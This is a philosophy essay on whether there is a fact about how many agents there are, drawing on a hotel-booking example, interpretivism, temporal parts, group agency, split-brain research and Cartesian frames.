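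But self-maintenance explains only why there was one organism. The guest's body would have maintained itself in the same way whether their liking for the sea lasted or disappeared overnight. The norms of self-maintenance also don't rank the two rooms, since a person can eat and sleep equally well in either. Sometimes people's values even conflict with these norms. A hunger striker may be doing what she thinks she should while her body is failing by metabolic standards.

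Barandiaran and colleagues allow that norms can also come from self-sustaining psychological or cultural patterns, which leaves room for a reply. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that their conditions don't mention being alive, and uses them to argue that groups, and people joined with machines, can be agents too. A liking for the sea could be part of such a pattern. Someone who swims makes friends who swim, the friends suggest more trips to the coast, and the trips sustain the liking. An evaluative standpoint could then maintain itself somewhat as a cell does, without anyone having to accept it repeatedly.

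This plausibly explains how some standpoints last, but one body can support more than one standpoint. A sailor might spend half of every year on a ship and half at home with his family. His routines and crewmates on the ship keep him adventurous and careless about money, while his children and neighbours at home keep him cautious and thrifty. Each pattern sustains itself for six months and returns the following year. The sailor is one agent if we count by metabolism, but he may be two if we count by self-sustaining patterns of value.

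## Is there a fact about how many agents there are?

The sailor who lives one way at sea and another at home may be one agent or two, depending on whether we count by metabolism or by patterns of value. There may be no further fact about how many agents he is. In that case, looking for what makes him one agent would be like looking for the true number of constellations, because the stars are real but people decided how to group them.

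This suggestion gets some support from interpretivism, the view that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be something whose behaviour makes best sense when we attribute them to it. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each developed a version. In Dennett's version, we take "the intentional stance" towards a chess computer, for example, when we predict its next move by asking what it would do if it wanted to win.

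Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out what a stranger believes and what their words mean at the same time. He compared this to a problem in decision theory. Suppose someone will pay at most 5 units for a lottery ticket. They may have a credence of 0.5 in winning a prize worth 10 units to them, or a credence of 0.1 in winning one worth 50, since both give the ticket an expected value of 5. To find out which, we have to look for a credence and a utility that together also fit the person's other choices.

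In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man, Karl, as a physical system, down to the charges on his particles, but nothing about his mind. We work out what he believes and wants using principles that everyone takes for granted about people. Karl should mostly believe and want what we would in his place, and whatever he does at a given time should have the highest expected utility by the beliefs and desires we attribute to him. Other principles connect his beliefs to his words. Karl's beliefs and desires are whichever ones "more or less" fit these principles.

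### Working out everything at once

According to the presupposition argument, we must settle which attitudes belong to one agent before we can ask whether they are consistent. An interpretivist can reply that we settle both together, just as we can solve x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 without knowing either number first. The reader who sorted a pile of unsigned letters by writer did something similar. That example defeats the argument only if being one agent is nothing more than being best interpreted as one, and an interpretivist would say that it is.

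The reply also allows an agent to be inconsistent, because an interpretation has to fit only more or less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interpretation costs 3 points for each agent and 2 points for each time an agent changes its mind for no reason. The cheapest interpretation wins:

| Behaviour | Cost with one agent | Cost with two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the sea on Monday and the city on Tuesday | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
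| Switches between the two every day for a week | 3 + 6 × 2 = 15 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

This scoring counts the hotel guest as one agent who was inconsistent, without assuming this at the start. It would count a guest who switched every day as two agents taking turns. Most people would probably call that guest one very indecisive person, so either they penalize an extra agent much more heavily than this scoring does, or they are counting human beings.

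But nothing seems to determine what the charges should be. If the charge for an agent were 2 points instead of 3, the two interpretations of the original guest would tie at 4. Davidson's teacher, W. V. O. Quine, had described ties of this kind in language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his example, in which someone says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. A translator could take the word to mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit-part", because the two are always present together. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

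An interpretivist could say the same about the number of agents at the hotel. We could then accept only what the tied interpretations share. They all include a liking for the sea on Monday and for the city on Tuesday, but they differ on the number of agents. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that people use many different standards when they attribute beliefs, so interpretivists should accept that what someone believes can be indeterminate between interpreters. Counts of agents might also vary with the interpreter's standards, since the hotel clerk wants to know who will turn up in August, while a friend may want to know whether the guest has gone back on a decision.

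Lewis doesn't use interpretation to count agents. He starts with Karl, so he has already decided which body's movements to explain. He lets Karl's desires change over time and asks only that each action make sense given the desires Karl has at the time. If Karl stayed at the hotel, both exchanges would pass this test, and both sets of desires would be Karl's only because we set out to interpret Karl. To count agents this way, we would have to start with the physical facts about the whole hotel and let the interpreter decide which movements to explain together.

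Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute a more basic step, the one from knowing all the physical facts to knowing what someone believes and wants. Interpretivists often take this step using representation theorems, which derive credences and utilities from preferences. But a film of a hand pushing $50 across a desk doesn't show what anyone preferred to what, and the theorems apply only once we have assigned preferences to someone. Interpretivism shows that counting agents needn't be circular, but it may not give a definite count.

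### Many more agents than we thought

Hedden removed identity over time from the requirements of rationality, but his view still depended on facts about which attitudes belong to one agent at a single moment. *Rationality and Synchronic Identity* (Hedden 2019) discusses puzzling cases in which it is unclear whether two contradictory beliefs belong to one agent or to two, and therefore whether anyone has been irrational. Hedden considers criteria for being a single agent at a given moment and rejects them.

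A criterion for counting agents is hard to find. If we count bodies, a company can't be an agent. If we count streams of consciousness, a company can be an agent only if it is conscious. If we require all of an agent's attitudes to be consistent, no agent can ever contradict itself.

Hedden proposes that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought. He compares this to mereological universalism, the view that any things at all make up a further object. On that view, your left shoe and the Moon together make up an object, though nobody has any use for a word for it. Similarly, the hotel guest and the clerk might together make up an agent. If the guest thinks the hotel is full and the clerk thinks it isn't, this agent has contradictory beliefs. We ignore it because we use words like "irrational" to try to get people to think again, and there is no point in telling the guest and the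 clerk as a pair that they have contradicted themselves.

Hedden's argument is about single moments, but we could extend it to longer stretches of time. We would then count one agent on Monday, another on Tuesday, and a third covering both days, and only the third would be inconsistent. A financial adviser would have good reason to pay attention to the two-day agent, while a doctor checking whether the guest was thinking clearly on Tuesday would care about the Tuesday agent.

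This solution is tidy, but it makes criticism easy to avoid. When the adviser says that $100 was wasted, Tuesday's guest can answer that the adviser is talking about somebody else. The adviser can only reply that it is more useful to think about the two-day agent, and Tuesday's guest may not find it useful.

### Parts of a life

Someone who thinks that people have different parts at different times has another reason to believe in many agents. Dietz (2018), in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, calls these parts subpersons. One of yours might last the whole year you are twenty, which is long enough to deliberate.

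Dietz asks us to imagine someone who comes into existence with exactly your body and mind, lives exactly as you will for the next five years, and then vanishes. This person would surely be an agent. The part of you that covers those five years would be intrinsically just like this person, so it seems it should be an agent too. One could reply that sometimes the only reason a thing isn't an agent is that it is part of a larger one. Dietz answers that we would then have to explain why that difference should matter to us.

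However, as Dietz acknowledges in a note, the same reasoning applies to the part of you that includes everything but your nose. If the argument shows that there is a five-year agent, it also seems to show that there is a noseless one. Most people would take this as a sign that something can be like an agent without being one.

If subpersons are agents anyway, their interests can conflict with those of the whole person. If you give up a holiday this year to save for old age, you will get something in return, but the part of you that ends this December won't. Dietz suggests that this might partly explain why people care more about the near future. Take a life that lasts from Monday to Friday, divide it only at midnight, and suppose that today is Wednesday. A part that includes today can start on any of three days and end on any of three, so there are 9 such parts. Of these, 6 will still exist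 on Thursday and 3 on Friday. A reward on Thursday therefore benefits more of today's agents than a reward on Friday.

The explanation is ingenious, but it shows what is wrong with counting agents this way. If we had divided the life every hour, there would have been thousands of agents, although nothing about the person would have changed. The philosopher Eric Olson has also argued that it is unclear how you could tell whether you were the whole person or one of the parts, because you would all have the same evidence. You might then not know whether you ought to save.

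There are also moral problems. Noonan (2025) discusses Mark Johnston's argument that, if these parts of people exist, ordinary and seemingly harmless activities become morally questionable. Years of hard study, for instance, might burden a part that never enjoys the results. The worry that nobody could hold Tuesday's part responsible for what Monday's part did seems less serious. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) points out that we already hold agents responsible for actions they didn't perform, as when a group acts together.

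In another of Dietz's examples, a machine will reverse climate change if two people press its buttons at the same moment. A twenty-year-old meets an older time-traveller, and they believe they are the same person at different ages. They agree that they ought to press both buttons, but then discover that they are two different people. It is hard to see why they should change their minds about the buttons, so at least some questions about what to do don't depend on how many agents there are.

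Dietz concludes that if parts of people can have reasons to act together, groups of people can too. But a group can have trouble reaching a consistent view even when each of its members has one.

### Three judges and one verdict

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents. They start from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q).

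| Judge | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three judges is consistent, but a majority believes that there was a contract, a majority believes that the defendant broke it, and a majority denies that both are true. The court could decide by the votes on the contract and the breach, but it would then award damages that two of the judges oppose. It could instead vote only on damages and reject them, but then it couldn't consistently accept the majority votes on both the contract and the breach.

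List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. For connected questions like these, no rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it allows the members to hold any consistent views, gives every member the same influence, and treats every question the same way. So a court that wants to be consistent has to break one of these conditions. If it puts P and Q first, for example, it no longer treats all the questions alike.

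Such a priority is part of an evaluative standpoint, and the judges' votes on the case don't supply it. The judges could vote separately on which procedure to use, but they would already need a way to settle that vote. List and Pettit think that a group can become an agent with views of its own when it organises itself to stay consistent in this way. The same pattern could arise within one person's life if the three rows were a man's opinions on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. He would be consistent each day, but he would contradict himself if he let the majority of days decide each question.

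### Rovane on agents that people make

Carol Rovane agrees that groups can be agents, but she thinks List and Pettit are wrong about individuals. They regard a human being as a natural person and a group as an artificial one. Rovane (2014) calls this combination unstable, because an agent's unity always comes from effort, whether in a group, a whole human life or part of one.

Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, defines an agent as a set of thoughts and actions that fall under a commitment to rational unity. Someone with this commitment tries to work out what would be best, all things considered, and criticises themselves for failing to act on their conclusions. The commitment is different from a tendency to be consistent, because someone may contradict themselves often and still have it, as long as they regard the contradictions as failures.

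The agent's boundary depends on what "all things" covers, and Rovane thinks projects determine this. Her main example is a philosophy department designing a doctoral programme. If the department just votes on each requirement, the only reason it can give students is how the votes went. So it collects all the considerations that anyone there thinks of and works out what they jointly support. The resulting reasons may not match any one professor's, but the department can defend them. While a professor is working on the programme, some of her thoughts belong to the department's point of view, while others, such as those about her garden, belong to a different, smaller agent.

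Most people would say that the professor is one agent who sometimes does things for the department. Rovane can reply that the professor may never try to combine the department's priorities with her own, and that this needn't be irrational. This seems possible, but it doesn't fit every department, since a professor who argues for a language requirement because she loves Greek is bringing her own priorities into the meeting.

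Rovane and Hedden both deny that each human being is automatically one agent, but they disagree about whether the guest and the clerk together form one. Hedden's proposal implies that the two may already form an agent that we have no reason to notice. Rovane thinks they don't form one until they take on a project that requires them to think as one.

On Rovane's account, the number of agents in the hotel case depends on what the guest takes into consideration. If Tuesday's guest treats Monday's reasons as ones they have to weigh, and is annoyed with themselves about the $100, there is one agent, who did badly. If Monday's reasons matter no more to them than the clerk's, there are two. This resembles Ferrero's account of identification, except that Rovane doesn't require continuity. Ferrero used continuity to exclude a student who takes up a dead teacher's work, but Rovane could allow that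 the teacher and the student had formed one agent for the sake of that work.

Her account faces a version of the old circularity. To combine the right thoughts, someone has to recognise which thoughts belong together. Rovane says this takes nothing beyond the thoughts themselves, because the recognition is part of what they are about. The professor's idea about a logic requirement, for example, is already an idea about what the department should do. But a department has no point of view until it forms one, so it can't be the first to see a reason to form it. The professors presumably see the reason, each from a point of view that already exists. Rovane says human beings start life without such a point of view and acquire it gradually, through projects that require unity on a much smaller scale than a whole life. This plausibly explains how agents grow, but it is less clear how the first and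 smallest one begins.

### Divided brains

Rovane also rejects Korsgaard's argument that a human being must be one agent at any moment because it has only one body to act with. She points out that people recover normal coordination soon after surgery that separates the brain's hemispheres. They do this automatically, without considering whether it is worthwhile, and animals that can't reason also coordinate their movements. So a well-coordinated body doesn't show that someone has a single deliberative point of view.

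Split-brain patients have become an important test of whether we can count minds at all. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres between the hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. In the classic experiments, a researcher briefly shows a picture on the patient's left, so that only the right hemisphere receives it. The patient says they saw nothing, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech, but they can pick out the matching object with their left hand. Thomas Nagel concluded in 1971 that the difficulty lies with the idea of "a single subject of experience and action", in a passage that *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* quotes.

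Yair Pinto and colleagues reported different results in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). The two patients they tested could report that a picture had appeared anywhere in their field of view. They could also say what it was and where it was far more often than by chance, and it made no difference whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. But they couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

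This evidence comes from only two patients, and it has other explanations. Deeper connections that the surgeons left intact may carry some information between the hemispheres, or one hemisphere may pick up cues from movements that the other controls. Some philosophers hold that such a patient has a single experience that includes both pictures, even though no single process of speech or reasoning can use all of it. That would explain why the patient fails to compare the pictures, but so would two separate experiences.

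In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), Tyler Santander and colleagues studied people who had undergone the operation. Cutting the whole band greatly reduced the coordination of activity between the hemispheres, but leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back was enough to preserve it.

If we cut those last fibres one at a time, it is hard to believe that cutting any single fibre would turn one mind into two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, argue that the number of conscious subjects could be a fraction or could be indeterminate. We can't imagine being 1.34 subjects, but they reply that we can't imagine a bat's experience of echolocation either, and bats may still have it.

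Conscious subjects may not be the same as agents. A split-brain patient whose hemispheres can't compare two pictures may still have one set of plans for the weekend, and on Rovane's view someone with an undivided brain may be several agents. Split-brain experiments make it harder to assume that the way brains work makes every human being exactly one agent. But they don't show that the number of agents depends on the observer, because a count can be vague even when observers don't affect it.

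### Where to draw the boundary

Abel and colleagues do think that agency depends on choices an observer makes. They use four conditions for being an agent, which they adapt from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue from research on reinforcement learning that a system can meet each of them relative to one choice and fail it relative to another:

- Boundary: a person using a stick can count as an agent that includes the stick or as one that doesn't. In a learning program built on a neural network, the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers.
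- Source of action: whether a system causes its own behaviour can depend on which variables we include when we describe the causes.
- Goals: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. We need a further principle to say which goals are meaningful.
- Adaptation: a program may always respond to the same input in the same way. We can call it adaptive because its output changes with its input, or not adaptive because its rule never changes.

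The point about goals rests on a known result about inferring rewards from behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so this reward function fits any system's behaviour. Observers usually exclude it because it explains nothing, but Abel and colleagues count excluding it as one of the observer's commitments.

The argument that the choice of boundaries between agents is arbitrary is philosophical, with a formal proof left to later work. We can accept the examples without accepting that conclusion. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it from the roadside or from another car, but whether the two cars collide doesn't. To show that the number of agents is like speed, we would need to show both that several boundaries are possible and that no facts about the system favour one of them.

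A mathematical theory called Cartesian frames makes such choices precise. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, represent a situation as a table, with the agent's options as rows, the possible states of its environment as columns, and the resulting outcomes in the cells. Suppose that the hotel guest can keep the city room or switch to the sea on Monday, and can leave the booking alone or change it on Tuesday. If we treat the guest as one agent for both days, only the weather belongs to the environment:

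| The guest's options | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, then leave alone | City, sun, $0 | City, rain, $0 |
| Keep, then change | Sea, sun, −$50 | Sea, rain, −$50 |
| Switch, then leave alone | Sea, sun, −$50 | Sea, rain, −$50 |
| Switch, then change | City, sun, −$100 | City, rain, −$100 |

We can also treat Monday's guest as the agent and move Tuesday's choice into the environment:

| Monday's options | Left alone, sun | Left alone, rain | Changed, sun | Changed, rain |
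|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | City, sun, $0 | City, rain, $0 | Sea, sun, −$50 | Sea, rain, −$50 |
| Switch | Sea, sun, −$50 | Sea, rain, −$50 | City, sun, −$100 | City, rain, −$100 |

Both tables have the same eight cells. One function f(x, y, z) gives the outcome in each cell from Monday's choice x, Tuesday's choice y and the weather z. In the first table the agent chooses x and y, and in the second it chooses only x. Garrabrant and colleagues call the second agent a subagent of the first, just as a player is a subagent of a team. They apply the same idea to commitment. If the guest made a booking that nobody could change, the guest would have fewer options, and the guest after the booking would count as a subagent of the guest before it.

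The theory describes these divisions clearly but gives no reason to prefer one. Its tables contain no utilities or probabilities, so they leave out almost everything an interpreter would use. The inverse of the operation that moves Tuesday's choice into the environment could move the weather into the agent, giving us an agent that chose both the room and whether it rained. Nobody would accept that description, because the guest's thoughts and desires lead to the choices on Monday and Tuesday but don't affect the weather. That difference is real even though the mathematics leaves it out, which suggests that some boundaries are better than others regardless of which one an observer chooses.

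### Who counts the observer?

If the number of agents depends on an observer's purposes, the observer must have purposes, and so must already be an agent of some kind. If a second observer has to decide whether the first is one agent or several, we face the regress that Barandiaran and colleagues wanted to avoid. Having two observers count each other wouldn't help, since each count would depend on the other.

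Lewis can stop the regress. He says that his all-knowing interpreter only dramatises the problem, which is how the physical facts about Karl determine Karl's beliefs and desires. Those facts could determine them even if nobody ever interpreted him. An observer could then be one agent because the best interpretation of the observer includes one agent, whether or not anybody has worked it out. But this means the number of agents no longer depends on anyone's purposes. If two interpretations are equally good, we can't use purposes to choose between them without bringing the observer back.

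An observer who accepts that tie in their own case faces a different problem. Suppose that Tuesday's guest has read all these philosophers and wants to know, before paying to change the booking, whether they are the agent who made it. They would need time to remember Monday, compare the interpretations and draw a conclusion. If their first and last thoughts during that time didn't belong together, nobody would have made the comparison. A series of short-lived interpreters could make it by leaving notes for one another, as one laboratory shift does for the next, but each would still have to understand a note long enough to add to it. So the guest can doubt whether they are the same agent as yesterday, but can't work through that doubt without treating at least a few minutes of thinking as one agent's.

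The guest's answer can also change what there is to interpret. If they decide that Monday's choice was theirs and keep the seaside room, an interpretation with one agent will fit their behaviour better than if they had paid to change back. Counting themselves as one agent may therefore make them easier to interpret as one. An outside observer could predict the guest's decision and count accordingly, but the guest can't use that prediction to decide, because it is a prediction of the decision they haven't yet made.
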